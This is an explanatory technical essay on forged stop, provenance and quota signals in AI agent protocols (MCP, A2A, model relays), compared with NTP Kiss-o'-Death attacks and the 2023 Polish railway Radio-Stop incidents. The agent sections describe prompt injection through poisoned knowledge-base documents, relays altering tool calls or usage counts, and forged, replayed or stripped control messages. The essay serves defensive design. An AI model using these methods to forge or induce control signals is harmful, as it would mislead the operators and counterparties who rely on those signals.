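# Forged stop, provenance and quota signals in agent protocols

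## Control fields and who can falsify them

An AI agent is a program that calls a language model in a loop. It gives the model a list of tools, carries out the tool calls the model returns, and includes the results in the next call. Many agents work with programs that other organisations run. An endpoint is any program that sends or receives protocol messages in such an arrangement, such as an agent, tool server, client or gateway. Endpoints mostly exchange content for the task, such as a price list or a delivery address. A control field is a message, or part of one, that changes what the receiver may do, such as an order to stop, a record of who approved a payment, or a statement of how much budget remains.

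Designers add these fields to keep agents safe, which also gives attackers a reason to forge them. One company can halt another's work with a forged stop. A false record of origin can cause an agent to treat stray text as an approved order, and a false budget figure can move money.

### One purchase, three control fields

Two open protocols matter most here. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) links AI applications to tools and data. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes a host application that runs several clients, each of which talks to exactly one server. The server offers tools that the model can ask to run. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google released in April 2025 and which reached version 1.0 in March 2026, links agents to each other. One agent, the client, hands another a task that has its own ID. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that the remote agent is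 opaque to the client, which gets the agent's public description (its Agent Card), a task ID and the states the task passes through, but can't see the agent's tools, memory or plan. The client therefore learns about the work only from protocol fields.

*Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) gives the example of a restaurant's agent that places an urgent order for ingredients. This section extends the example by one hop. The kitchen agent delegates the purchase over A2A to a buying agent, which calls a wholesaler's order server over MCP. The buying agent reaches its language model through a relay, a company that resells access to models.

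Suppose the chef changes the menu, so the kitchen agent sends the buying agent a cancel request. This is a halt signal, a control field that tells the receiver to stop, suspend or cancel something. A2A requires only the task's ID in that request. The buying agent then tries to stop work, following cancellation rules that differ between the two protocols.

If the order goes ahead, the wholesaler wants evidence that the restaurant agreed to pay. Jones and Blount assign this role to the Agentic Payment Protocol (AP2), which supplies verifiable proof that someone authorised the purchase. That proof is a provenance record, which states where content or an instruction came from and who handled it. The order server relies on this record when it charges an account and ships the fish.

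The relay returns each of the model's answers with a count of the tokens used. Tokens are the fragments of text by which providers bill. The count is a quota claim, a statement of how much of a limited resource has been used, remains or may be requested. The buying agent subtracts the count from its budget and stops when the budget reaches zero. A quota claim can therefore stop the agent without looking like a halt signal.

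### Where an attacker can stand

An off-path attacker can send packets to the victim but cannot read the victim's traffic. In A2A, an obvious target for such an attacker is the webhook, a web address that a client can register to receive task updates from the remote agent without holding a connection open. Anybody who learns the address can post there too. Ghumare describes two protections that force the attacker to guess a secret: the agent must present credentials that the client supplied at registration, and the receiver must check that the task ID is one it created. Task IDs are easier to guess if a server returns different errors for a task that does not exist and a task that the caller may not see, so Ghumare tells builders to return the same error for both.

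Intermediaries are much better placed to falsify control fields, and there are many of them. *AEX* (2026), a proposal for tracing messages through several hops, lists gateways, reverse proxies, logging components and middleware that inserts default settings or policy text. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 relays that offered GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. In the first round, four relays returned tool calls although the request had disabled them; in a repeat 11 to 18 days later, none did. The team confirmed no injected content in 3,332 screened responses. That is mildly reassuring, but the requests were harmless and self-contained, and a relay operator who wanted to attack would presumably wait for an agent with credentials and live tools. The study is therefore better evidence of what a relay can change than of how often relays do so maliciously.

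An attacker who can write content that the agent reads does not need a position on the network. In one attack in *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025), the attacker only had to alter a document in the agent's knowledge base and wait for an ordinary user's request to retrieve it. This kind of attacker cannot write to the protocol's own fields, but *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of MCP security, points out that many MCP implementations keep context, metadata and executable instructions together without strong isolation. Text that only looks like an approval may therefore sit beside a real one. The planted text may also lead the agent to send a real cancel request. This is an induced signal, meaning a genuine signal that an attacker tricks its legitimate sender into issuing.

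Identity checks do not stop a dishonest endpoint with valid credentials, because it is who it claims to be. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (Louck, Stulman and Dvir, 2025) includes such rogue agents among its assumed adversaries, along with interceptors and people who inject prompts. Someone who steals a signing key gets the same powers. *Modelstamp* (2026), which describes a tool for checking machine-learning files before a program loads them, reports a test of this case in which a holder of the trusted secret could authenticate replacement evidence.

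| Attacker | Halt signal | Provenance record | Quota claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-path sender | Can forge one if the receiver accepts guessable details | Rarely: the record must fit an exchange the attacker cannot see | Can forge one if the receiver accepts bare status messages |
| Intermediary | Can write or alter an unsigned one; can delay or drop any | Can alter an unsigned one; can strip a signed one | Can alter an unsigned one, and is often the party that reports it |
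| Author of content | Can induce a genuine one | Can imitate one inside the agent's context | Can run up real usage by giving the agent needless work |
| Dishonest endpoint | Can send any stop that its credentials allow | Can misstate what it received or did | Can misstate its own use or need |
| Key thief | Can send whatever the victim could | Can sign whatever the victim could | Can report whatever the victim could |

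### Five questions for any control field

Before acting on a control field, a receiver needs to establish five things. Each of the cases, from network time to current agent protocols, resulted from at least one that the receiver did not check or could not determine.

1. Who sent it? Authentication is proof of which party sent a message and that nobody altered it.
2. May they? Authority is the sender's right to issue this order to this receiver.
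3. What does it apply to? Binding ties a signal verifiably to one target, task, scope and content, so that nobody can reuse it for another.
4. Is it current? Freshness is proof that a signal belongs to the present exchange, usually by a nonce (a number used once) or an expiry time. A receiver that does not check freshness is open to replay, in which an attacker sends a recorded genuine message again where it no longer applies.
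5. Is it true? The usage figure may be wrong, or the emergency behind the stop may not exist.

Authenticating an agent does not give it authority. A2A lets an agent sign its Agent Card, and Ghumare explains that the client can use the signature to check that nobody changed the card, but must still decide whether to delegate work to the organisation behind the key. Knowing a task's ID should not by itself grant access to the task either. An agent moves a task into A2A's AUTH_REQUIRED state when it needs a credential or a person's approval. Despite the state's name, entering it authorises nothing, and a credential obtained during one interruption does not automatically cover later messages on the same task. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) notes that the current draft of the protocol does not define how far an approval extends, how long it lasts or how anyone withdraws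 it, so each implementer has to decide.

*Cryptographic Binding Should Not Be Optional* (2025) traces the advice on binding to Martín Abadi and Roger Needham, who in 1996 advised protocol designers to make the context of messages explicit. The standard example of what can go wrong without binding is Gavin Lowe's 1995 attack on the Needham–Schroeder public-key protocol. Nothing in that protocol tied a random nonce to its owner, so an adversary could present another party's nonce as their own. Every message in the attack came from the expected cryptography, but a value from one conversation also worked in another.

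### What a signature proves

A message authentication code (MAC) is a short tag, *t* = MAC(*K*, *m*), that the sender computes from the message *m* and a secret key *K* shared with the receiver. The receiver recomputes the tag and checks that it matches the one sent. Anyone without *K* has a negligible chance of producing a matching tag, and changing even one character of *m* invalidates the old tag. HMAC, a common type of MAC, builds the tag from a hash function.

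A digital signature uses two keys. The signer computes *s* = Sign(*private key*, *m*) for a message *m*, and anybody with the matching public key can check *s* against *m* but cannot make a new signature. With a MAC, both holders of the key can make valid tags, so in a dispute a tag cannot show a third party which of them wrote the message. *Modelstamp* lists this limit for its own HMAC, along with a lack of freshness, which means that an old message with a valid tag stays valid.

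Either tool shows the receiver that someone with the key committed to exactly these bytes. If the message includes a target and a time, and the receiver compares them with its own situation, the same check supports binding and freshness as well as authentication. A second signed document can support authority, for instance a certificate in which the restaurant's owner states that the kitchen agent may cancel orders. Neither tool can show that the message is true, because truth depends on how the bytes relate to the world, and the computation examines only the bytes.

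In the relay study, Wu and colleagues found that five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official interface did for identical requests. The team could read account balances at six services. At all six, the charges matched the reported usage to the cent, and at one the bill included the extra tokens. If that relay had signed its count, the signature would have verified. The team found the discrepancy only by sending the same request to the official provider, and even then could not tell whether the relay had changed the count or added hidden text to the request. If it had added text, the count was accurate and the customer was paying for input nobody had asked for.

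A signature still has some use when a relay lies, because the relay cannot easily disown a false statement it has signed. That statement may help the customer in court or in a refund claim, but only after the customer has lost the money.

### A stop message, one field at a time

Suppose the restaurant runs a gateway that shares a key with the buying agent and tags messages for all the restaurant's agents, filling in the name of whichever agent made the request. The kitchen agent wants to drop the items that it has not yet paid for. The gateway sends:

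```
{
  "verb":   "cancel",
  "target": "buyer.example/tasks/order-4471",
  "scope":  "unpaid-items",
  "issuer": "kitchen-agent",
  "nonce":  "b7e19c04d25a8f63",
  "expiry": "2026-10-07T14:05:00Z",
  "tag":    HMAC(K, the six fields above)
}
```

Both sides must compute the tag over identical bytes, but JSON, the text format of the message, allows the same data to be written in different orders and with different spacing. A2A handles this for Agent Cards by converting each card to one canonical form before signing it, and the stop message needs the same treatment. Each of the following cases either leaves one field outside the tag, so that an attacker on the route can rewrite it, or omits that field from the message.

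If the authentication tag does not cover the verb, an attacker can record a harmless status query about an order, change the verb to "cancel", and produce a forged stop that passes authentication.

If a message is not bound to a specific target, an attacker can redirect it. For example, an attacker could use the kitchen's cancellation of order 4471 to cancel order 4472 as well, or to halt work at another agent that holds the same key.

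If a stop's scope is unprotected, an attacker can widen it, for example from "unpaid-items" to "entire-order". An attacker who profits from the sale could instead narrow the scope until the stop covers nothing.

The tag must cover the issuer field, or one agent can use another's rights. For example, a stock-taking agent that may not cancel orders could ask the gateway for a cancellation, and the gateway would truthfully tag the request as coming from the stock-taker. If the tag does not cover the issuer, the stock-taker can change the issuer to "kitchen-agent" and use the kitchen agent's rights. This is impersonation within a group that shares a key. Giving each agent its own signing key mostly prevents the attack, because the key already identifies the issuer.

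Without the nonce, an attacker can replay a message until it expires. For example, the kitchen cancels its unpaid items at 14:00 and adds sea bass at 14:02. At 14:03 the attacker resends the cancellation, which removes the sea bass from the order.

Without an expiry time, an intermediary could hold back a genuine stop and release it the following week if the order was still open. The nonce check wouldn't catch this, because the buying agent would never have seen that nonce. The expiry also limits how long the receiver has to remember old nonces. *Breaking the Protocol* (2026) proposes an MCP extension with a very similar message, containing a server ID, timestamp, nonce and HMAC. The client remembers 1,000 nonces per server and accepts each for 30 seconds. If it discards the oldest nonces when its memory is full, a server that sends more than about 33 messages a second pushes out nonces that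 are still valid, which makes replay possible again.

No arrangement of fields makes the message arrive. An intermediary that drops the stop has forged nothing, and the buying agent sees only silence.

### When the receiver cannot complete the check

An attacker can also strip the tag and hope that the receiver accepts unsigned messages from older software. The extension in *Breaking the Protocol* has three settings for handling unsigned servers. The permissive setting, which is the default during migration, accepts an older server with a warning. A second setting prompts the user, and the strict setting rejects every unsigned server. To make stripping harder, the client also records which servers have presented valid credentials and warns if one later presents none.

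When an endpoint cannot complete a check, a permissive (fail-open) design lets the action proceed and a strict (fail-closed) design blocks it. There is a strong case for failing closed on payment approvals, so that the wholesaler's server does not charge the account if it cannot verify the record. The choice is harder for an unverifiable quota claim, because failing open may allow unlimited spending and failing closed may let any network fault end the work.

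The terms "fail open" and "fail closed" can be confusing for halt signals because they refer to the purchase, not the stop. A buying agent that fails open ignores a stop it cannot verify and keeps buying, even if the stop was a real emergency order. One that fails closed pauses, so anyone who can send it an unverifiable message can halt its purchases. The right choice depends on how much harm a wrongful halt would do compared with a missed one, as the Polish railway case illustrates.

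### Why an encrypted connection is not enough

With TLS, the encryption behind secure web addresses, the server uses a certificate to prove that it controls the name the client asked for, and both sides detect changes to data in transit. These measures are still necessary because TLS protects only one connection, and the buying agent's connection ends at the relay.

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes how the router terminates the client's TLS session and opens a separate one to the model provider, holding the message in plain text between the two. The buying agent can verify that the usage figure came from the router, but not whether the router or the provider wrote it. The figure can therefore be false even when both connections are secure. According to *MCP Does Not Stand for Misuse Cryptography Protocol* (2025), MCP has no built-in way to verify a message's origin or to show that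 nobody modified it in transit. The July 2026 version of MCP makes routing and metering easier for intermediaries. The Model Context Protocol (2026) release post explains that this version puts method and tool names into HTTP headers, so gateways and rate limiters don't have to parse the body.

Access tokens have a similar limit. A token in a request's header shows the next server that the sender holds it. Ghumare warns that if agents pass the token along a chain inside their messages, every agent in the chain can read it. Any of those agents could then use it.

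The originator can remedy this by signing the field itself, so that the proof travels with the field through every relay. But gateways legitimately rewrite messages, for example to convert formats or add defaults, and any such change breaks a signature over the whole message. *AEX* tries to accommodate both signing and rewriting by letting a verifier reconstruct a commitment to the request the client actually sent, and by having explicitly trusted intermediaries record their changes to the output in a chain that an auditor can follow. The client still has to decide which intermediaries to trust.

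It also matters whether the protocol requires the signature. Louck and colleagues tested the Agent Communication Protocol, a separate standard until it merged into A2A in August 2025. It made signatures on message parts optional. In configurations that did not enforce them, they found integrity failures and data leaks.

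## Forged rate-limit replies in the Network Time Protocol

Computers use the Network Time Protocol (NTP) to set their clocks over the internet. Its authentication is optional too, and few operators turn it on. In 2015 four researchers at Boston University found that an attacker anywhere on the internet could block a client's time requests to its server for days by sending the client one packet. The packet was a forged Kiss-o'-Death, the reply an overloaded server sends to make a client query it less often or stop.

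### How a client asks for the time

NTP servers form a hierarchy. Those at the top take the time from a reference clock such as a GPS receiver, and each layer below takes it from the layer above. An administrator gives each client a list of servers, usually three to five. Malhotra, Cohen and colleagues report in *Attacking the Network Time Protocol* (NDSS security conference, February 2016) that the Mac operating system of the time came with only one server configured.

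The client queries each server at intervals, by default between 64 and 1,024 seconds apart. Each query and reply produce four timestamps:

- T1 is the client's clock when it sends the query.
- T2 is the server's clock when the query arrives.
- T3 is the server's clock when it sends the reply.
- T4 is the client's clock when the reply arrives.

The reply contains T1, T2 and T3, and the client adds T4 itself. It then computes the round-trip delay δ and the offset θ between the two clocks:

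δ = (T4 − T1) − (T3 − T2)

θ = ½ [(T2 − T1) + (T3 − T4)]

Suppose the server's clock is five seconds ahead, the network takes 0.02 seconds each way and the server needs 0.01 seconds to answer. If T1 is 0, then T2 is 5.02, T3 is 5.03 and T4 is 0.05. The delay is 0.04 seconds and the offset is 5 seconds. The offset formula assumes that messages take equally long in both directions. A client needs at least eight messages, and sometimes hundreds, before it synchronises to a server.

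T1 also lets the client check that a reply matches its query, because the server copies T1 from the query into the reply as the origin timestamp. Mills (2010), in *NTPv4 Specification*, the current standard, calls a packet that fails this test "bogus". T1 works as a nonce here, since an off-path attacker who wants to forge a reply hasn't seen the query and has to guess the value. Malhotra and colleagues estimate that T1 contains about 32 unpredictable bits, which gives one guess about one chance in four billion. A match shows only that whoever replied had seen the query. It doesn't identify the sender, because an intermediary on the route also sees every query.

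### What the Kiss-o'-Death was for

The US standards agency NIST and the US Naval Observatory run public time servers that handle up to ten thousand packets a second. The University of Delaware's *Rate Management and the Kiss-o'-Death Packet*, part of the documentation for ntpd, the reference NTP software, explains that the excess traffic they had to defend against usually comes from broken clients that send a query every second or faster. On one occasion a design fault made more than 750,000 clients do this, and such floods have lasted for days. A server can drop the excess queries, but a client that gets no reply receives no signal to slow down.

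A server can send a Kiss-o'-Death packet to tell a client to stop or slow down. The packet is formatted like an ordinary reply, but the field for the server's layer contains zero, and the reference ID, which normally identifies the server's time source, contains a four-letter code. A client that receives DENY or RSTR must stop sending to that server, and one that receives RATE must slow down. For RATE, Mills wrote that the client must "reduce its polling interval", which would make it ask more often. In the later best-practice guide *Network Time Protocol BCP*, Reilly (2019) tells clients to increase the interval.

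A RATE packet is a halt signal based on a claim about usage, like an AI service's notice that a customer has spent its quota. The packet's poll field contains an exponent *p*, and an ntpd client that accepts the packet stops querying the server for at least 2^*p* seconds. The standard caps *p* at 17, which is about 36 hours, and the Boston team confirmed in the lab that ntpd obeyed that value. The software also accepted larger values. With *p* = 25, the client should stop for 2^25 seconds, a little over a year, but nobody ran the test for that long.

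### Forging the packet

The attack has the catalogue number CVE-2015-7704 in the public register of software flaws. It takes four steps:

1. The attacker sends the victim an ordinary time query. By default ntpd answers anyone, even on a laptop that has no business serving time, and the reference ID in its answer reveals the address of the server it currently follows.
2. The attacker sends the victim a RATE packet with a large poll value, putting the server's address in the sender field.
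3. The victim stops querying that server. If it has others on its list, it may switch to one of them.
4. The attacker queries the victim again. If the reference ID has changed, the attacker forges another RATE packet from the new server, and carries on until the victim has no server left that it will follow.

After that, the attacker only has to renew each silence before it runs out. The origin timestamp should have prevented this, since a reply must echo the timestamp in the victim's query and the attacker never sees those queries. But Mills's instructions for Kiss-o'-Death packets list the actions a client must take without explicitly repeating the timestamp test, and ntpd didn't apply the test to those packets. In the lab, versions 4.2.6p5 and 4.2.8p3 both accepted a Kiss-o'-Death with a made-up origin timestamp. The slides for Malhotra, Cohen and colleagues' conference talk, *Attacking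 the Network Time Protocol (NTP)* (2016), show each field of such a packet, including an invented origin timestamp of 29 July 2015.

The number of machines at risk is uncertain. Scans between January and July 2015 found about 13.1 million addresses that potentially ran NTP servers, and Malhotra and colleagues take over 13 million to be the number that answer the query in step 1. But a machine that answers the query is vulnerable only if it also obeys Kiss-o'-Death packets, and the team tested only the 4.2.6 and 4.2.8 series for that. Some servers reported their software version in the May 2015 data. Of these, about 740,000 ran one of those two series, and nearly two million ran version 4.1.1, from 2001. The tests therefore don't fully support the claim that a single machine could disable NTP on most of the internet's clients. *Bug 1271070 (CVE-2015-7704)*, Red Hat's record of the flaw (Prpič,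 2015), lists the affected versions as 4.2.6, and 4.2.8 up to 4.2.8p3. According to the same record, Red Hat Enterprise Linux 5 and 6.4 were unaffected because their version of ntpd didn't support Kiss-o'-Death packets.

A client without a time server relies on its own clock, which does little damage if the clock is good. But the clock on a virtual machine or a heavily loaded machine can drift, and many other systems depend on accurate time. Amazon's storage service, for example, requires each request to have a timestamp within 15 minutes of its own clock. On 19 November 2012 the clocks on two of the Naval Observatory's servers went back about 12 years, apparently without any attacker, and authentication servers, telephone exchanges and routers failed.

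### The echo as a repair

The Boston team began telling vendors about the flaw on 20 August 2015. That October, ntpd 4.2.8p4 extended the origin timestamp test to Kiss-o'-Death packets, and Red Hat shipped its own fix on 26 October. Reilly later made it a rule that clients accept a Kiss-o'-Death packet only if its origin timestamp is valid.

This defence needs no keys, certificates or changes to the servers, which already copied the query's timestamp into their replies. It stops every attacker who can't see the query, which includes nearly all potential attackers when a service is open to the whole internet.

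This check depends on the expected timestamp staying secret and intact, and ntpd's developers needed several attempts to ensure both. Prpič noted on 22 October 2015 that the patch in 4.2.8p4 was incomplete. Another flaw came from the protection against replay, in which a client sets the stored timestamp to zero once it has accepted a reply. The maintainers' *NTP BUG 2945* describes a logic error that then let through packets with an origin timestamp of zero whenever the client had no query outstanding, so an attacker no longer had to guess the value. Red Hat's *Bug 1299442 (CVE-2015-8138)* notes that this made it possible again to forge Kiss-o'-Death packets, and also to send false time.

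The maintainers fixed the error in 4.2.8p6, on 19 January 2016, but a later change reintroduced it. Launchpad's *CVE 2016-7431* records that it remained until 4.2.8p9 that November. Version 4.2.8p9 had a different flaw, which the maintainers describe in *NTP BUG 3361*. A forged packet could reset the stored timestamp, which made the client reject the server's genuine replies. An attacker could therefore cut the client off without any halt signal. The maintainers fixed this flaw on 21 March 2017.

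### Making the real server send it

Even a perfect timestamp test doesn't stop the other attack in the NDSS paper, "priming the pump" (CVE-2015-7705), in which the attacker sends packets to the server instead of the client.

Servers count queries by source address, but NTP runs over UDP, which lets a sender forge that address. The attacker sends the server a stream of queries with the client's address as the source, and the server counts them as a flood from the client. When the client sends its next real query, the server replies with a Kiss-o'-Death and copies in the origin timestamp, as it does for any reply. The client checks the timestamp, finds a match and stops querying the server.

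This is an induced signal. The packet comes from the right server, answers the client's current query and hasn't changed on the way, so it passes every test the client can apply. The server's count is wrong because the server never authenticated the queries it was counting. Signing the reply would not have corrected that error.

Ignoring the packet doesn't protect the client either. Under the default settings documented by the University of Delaware, a server drops any query that arrives less than two seconds after the last one from the same address, and sends a Kiss-o'-Death only if the operator has enabled it. One forged query a second from the client's address should therefore be enough to make the server drop all the client's real queries. *NTP BUG 2901*, the ntpd maintainers' notice on both attacks, adds that the forged stream might also lead a firewall at the server to block the client.

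Priming the pump is still weaker than forging a Kiss-o'-Death, because the attacker has to send several packets for each Kiss-o'-Death instead of one and can't choose how long the client stays silent. The server normally copies the poll value from the client's own query, and clients don't go above 10 by default, so each Kiss-o'-Death silences the client for about 17 minutes. The attacker must then repeat the attack to keep the client silent.

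*The Impact of DNS Insecurity on Time* (Jeitner, Shulman and Waidner, 2020) describes an attack that moves clients onto time servers the attacker runs. The attacker plants a false record in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as pool.ntp.org into addresses. A client that is starting up looks up the name and gets the attacker's servers. A client that is already running has its servers and doesn't look again, so the attacker uses those servers' rate limiting to silence them just long enough for the client to give up on them and ask DNS for replacements. The attacker's servers can then set the client's clock. This is worse than leaving the clock to drift, because the halt signal is used to replace the servers the client trusted.

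### What the other repairs cost

The maintainers had no fix for the "priming the pump" attack in NTP 4.2.8p4. "All we can do is warn when it is happening," they wrote in their notice. Malhotra and colleagues discuss three possible solutions, each of which involves a trade-off.

The simplest fix is to abolish the Kiss-o'-Death and every other form of rate limiting. Nobody could then cause a server to refuse a client, but the server would have no defence of its own the next time 750,000 broken clients sent it requests.

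Another defence is to make clients authenticate their queries, so that the server can count each query against the client that sent it. In 2015 this was hardly practical for a public service. NTP could attach a tag computed with a shared key, but somebody had to deliver the key by hand. NIST gave keys only to users who registered once a year, by post or fax. Autokey, the automatic alternative, had such serious weaknesses that one of ntpd's lead developers advised everyone to stop using it. A new design was in progress, but the draft at the time authenticated only the server's replies, which would not have stopped the attack because the attacker forges queries.

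The third idea comes from DNS, where servers answer a random share of queries even from an address that is over its limit. An NTP server that did the same would still occasionally give the time to the victim of a priming attack. If it answered one query in four, a client that needs eight good replies would collect them in about 32 queries. However, the server would also answer some of the queries in a real flood, and synchronisation would take several times as long. The method would also help only if clients limited how long they stay silent. Reilly sets that limit at a poll value of 13, a little over two hours, and treats even one RATE packet with a high poll value as a possible sign of attack.

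Operators can also make the client harder to find. For machines that don't serve time, Reilly advises dropping everything except replies from known servers, which blocks the lookup in step 1. But a time query is also the easiest way to check that an NTP client is healthy, so whoever monitors the machine needs an exception. The ntpd maintainers call restricting queries "heavy-handed" and prefer BCP 38, a long-standing recommendation that networks refuse to forward packets with false source addresses. It would stop both attacks, but only if the attacker's network enforces it, which the victim can't control.

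### When a failed check ends the connection

Some operators did turn authentication on, but attackers could exploit the checks themselves. In NTP's broadcast mode, a server sends the time unprompted to many clients at once. Because there is no query, there is no timestamp to echo, so the server sets that field to zero. To protect these messages, the server adds a tag computed with a key it shares with all its clients.

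Talos' *Network Time Protocol Authenticated Preemptable Modes Denial-of-Service Vulnerability* (2016), a report from Cisco's security researchers on a flaw that Malhotra found, describes how ntpd handled a packet with a wrong tag (CVE-2015-7979). It correctly rejected the packet, but also deleted its association with the server, which is its record of that server and of the measurements so far. An off-path attacker with no key could therefore erase the client's progress with one badly tagged packet. *Attacking NTP's Authenticated Broadcast Mode* (Malhotra and Goldberg, 2016) reports that one malformed packet per query interval is enough to stop a client from ever synchronizing. Talos lists ntpd 4.2.8p3 and a version of NTPsec, a separate branch of the software, as tested. The researchers told the vendors on 7 October 2015, and warned them on 23 October that the flaw affected not only broadcast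 mode but every association that ntpd marks as preemptible, meaning that ntpd is free to drop it. The report was published on 19 January 2016, with the release of ntpd 4.2.8p6.

Stephen Gray and Matthew Van Gundy of Cisco found the same mistake in the handling of crypto-NAKs, the short error messages an NTP server sends when it can't authenticate a client's packet. Talos' *Network Time Protocol Crypto-NAK Preemptible Association Denial of Service Vulnerability* (2016) quotes the code, including a comment that the server might have just changed its keys, so the client should clear the association and start again. For preemptible associations, the client did this without checking where the message came from. An attacker who knew the server's address could forge a crypto-NAK every second and prevent the client from ever synchronising (CVE-2016-1547). The flaw was present in ntpd 4.2.8p3 and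 4.2.8p4, and in NTPsec. CERT, which coordinates reports of software flaws, told the NTP developers about it on 19 January 2016, the day the broadcast flaw became public. The crypto-NAK flaw became public on 26 April.

In both cases an error had become a halt signal that anybody could send by failing authentication. This is hard to avoid with the crypto-NAK, because a server that shares no working key with the client cannot sign its report of a failed check. The designers could, however, choose how the client responded. Talos recommends that the client discard any packet that fails authentication without changing its own state. The standard had been less strict. Mills has the client update its state variables before discarding a bogus packet. He requires no action on crypto-NAKs, however, and Talos suggests that clients could ignore them.

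This rule doesn't stop a client from posing as the server in broadcast mode, where all the clients share one key with the server. Reilly restricts the mode to trusted networks for this reason, and Malhotra and Goldberg advise against it unless a firewall protects both sides. The patches also didn't end attacks that block synchronisation in this mode. *Preventing Time Synchronization in NTP's Broadcast Mode* (2020) presents another, new since ntpd 4.2.8p13 came out in March 2019, that sends forged packets to the client and the server and works with or without authentication.

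### What Network Time Security authenticates

In 2020, *RFC 8915*, by Franke, Sibold and colleagues, defined Network Time Security (NTS), a form of NTP authentication that doesn't require keys to be sent by post. NTS begins with a TLS connection between the client and a key server, from which the two derive one key for queries and another for replies. The client also receives a supply of cookies. In the suggested format, each cookie contains the client's two keys, encrypted so that only the time servers can read them. The time servers therefore don't need to store keys for millions of clients.

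Every time query then includes a cookie, a random identifier at least 32 bytes long and an authentication tag. The server decrypts the cookie to get the keys and uses them to check the tag. Its reply repeats the identifier and includes a new tag. The identifier does the job of the origin timestamp, but with at least 256 random bits instead of roughly 32. The client discards any time reply with the wrong identifier or an invalid tag "without further processing", as Talos had asked.

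Halt signals get weaker protection than the time does:

| Message from the server | What the client must verify | What the client then does |
|---|---|---|
| Time reply | Identifier and authentication tag | Uses the time |
| RATE, DENY or RSTR | Identifier, once the server has sent it an authentic packet | Obeys |
| NTS NAK ("I could not verify your query") | The same | Waits for the next poll before it acts |

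Franke and colleagues acknowledge that Kiss-o'-Death replies are not authenticated. The identifier stops off-path attackers from forging them, as the timestamp did after 2015. But the client sends it unencrypted, so an intermediary can read it and copy it into a forged DENY that the client will accept. An intermediary can also cut the client off by dropping its packets, but only while on the route. A client that has accepted a DENY, or a RATE with a long interval, still sends no requests after the attacker has gone. The effect depends largely on the software. Versions 4.2.6 and 4.2.8 of ntpd ignored DENY and RSTR, contrary to the standard, and a client that follows Reilly's limit recovers from a RATE within a few hours.

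The NTS NAK is the successor to the crypto-NAK, and its designers clearly had the old flaw in mind. A server sends one when it can't decrypt the cookie or verify the query, for instance because its operator has deleted a stolen key. Like the crypto-NAK, the message has no authentication tag, and for the same reason. But the client doesn't drop anything when it receives one. It should wait until its next poll in case a valid reply arrives. If none does, it should go back to the key server and keep polling with the old keys until it has new ones. A single forged NAK therefore has almost no effect on the client as long as real replies still get through.

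An intermediary who forges NAKs and blocks the real replies can send the client back to the key server and then make that connection fail too. A carelessly written client might then conclude that NTS is broken and fall back to plain NTP, where the attacker can set its clock. Franke and colleagues say that software should not fall back unless the user explicitly asks for it. Forged NAKs can also send many clients to the key server at once, which may overload it because its public-key operations are orders of magnitude slower than the checks on ordinary time packets. To limit the load, the suggested rule is for a client to wait 10 seconds after its first failed attempt and multiply the wait by 1.5 after each further failure, up to five days.

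NTS lets a server tell a client's real queries from forged ones, as Malhotra and colleagues had asked. Whether this defeats priming the pump depends on how the server counts queries. If it still counts them by source address, an attacker can use up the client's allowance with unauthenticated queries. The server then refuses the client's next NTS query with a RATE packet that contains the right identifier, and the client must obey. Counting only verified queries prevents this attack by off-path attackers, but requires the server to check each query cryptographically before deciding whether to refuse it. An intermediary could still use up the allowance by recording a real query and resending it repeatedly, because NTS protects the client from replay but not the server. The designers of NTS considered replayed queries harmless to a server that keeps no record of its clients, but a server that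 limits rates does keep such a record.

NTS protects only NTP's client-server mode. Broadcast servers and peers that exchange time as equals still rely on shared keys, if their operators use authentication at all.

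## The Polish railway stop signal that anyone could send

The echoed timestamp that protects NTP clients can't protect an emergency stop, because whoever sees the danger sends the stop without first receiving a query. Poland's railways use such a signal, called Radio-Stop. A short radio transmission triggers the emergency brake on every train in range whose radio is on the same channel, and the onboard equipment doesn't check who sent it.

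### The stops of August 2023

Late on 25 August 2023, somebody near Szczecin, in north-west Poland, began sending the signal repeatedly. *Radio-Stop nie wiadomo skąd* (2023), an article in the Polish railway magazine *Z Biegiem Szyn*, reports that the Russian national anthem came over the railway radios at the same time. CFTS's *Unauthorized interference in railway operations causing train stoppages increases in Poland* cites a railway spokeswoman, who said more than 20 trains stopped at about 23:30 and traffic resumed at around 02:00.

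The next trains were stopped on Sunday 27 August near Białystok, on the other side of the country. According to Radio Kielce's *Policja zatrzymała dwóch mężczyzn*, five trains stopped at about 7:00 after a false signal at Łapy station and set off again within minutes. Five passenger trains stopped at about noon on the line from Sokółka to Szepietowo. Police arrested two men that day, aged 24 and 29. According to Notes from Poland's *Policeman among those arrested over disruption of Poland's train system* (2023), they were accused of sending three false signals on Sunday morning. The older man was a serving police officer. Polskie Radio's *Polish police fires officer suspected of unauthorised stopping of trains* (2023) reports that a court ordered both men held for three months and that the police dismissed the officer.

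The arrests didn't end the disruption. The network operator's spokesman said in TVN24's *Another series of train stoppages due to false alarms* that false signals had stopped 25 passenger trains in four regions by 13:00 on Tuesday 29 August. *Poland investigates further cases of railway disruptions* names the regions as Łódzkie, Mazowieckie, Opolskie and Pomorskie.

Radio Gdańsk's *False emergency signals halt trains across Poland* (2023) reports that nearly 100 trains were stopped or delayed over the weekend. The incidents above account for only about 30 stopped trains before Tuesday, so the larger figure presumably includes trains delayed behind them and perhaps trains affected by smaller incidents.

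The secretary of the government's national security committee said he had no doubt that Russia was behind the stops, but the deputy coordinator of the secret services said he had no information to show it. The operator said that passengers had been in no danger and that Radio-Stop was not part of the system that controls traffic.

Forged stops were also nothing new. The rail regulator had counted between 482 and 709 unauthorised uses in every year from 2018 to 2022.

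### Why the signal has no key

In August 1980, a freight train near Otłoczyn set off without permission on a line where a passenger train was approaching. The dispatchers knew the trains were about to collide but could not stop either one, and 67 people died. According to *Radio-Stop nie wiadomo skąd*, the crash led to the decision to introduce Radio-Stop.

An open signal suits such an emergency because the first person to see the danger may be a dispatcher, a track worker or the driver of another train, and may have only seconds to act. If stops needed authentication, that person's radio would need a valid key that every nearby train recognised, whichever company ran it. A radio that had missed the last key update could not stop any train, and its owner might not find out until the emergency.

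There is also no easy way to distribute the keys. If the whole railway shared one key, a single stolen radio would expose it. If each radio had its own key, every train would need a current list of thousands of senders. Certificates would remove the need for the list, but they expire and would have to be renewed.

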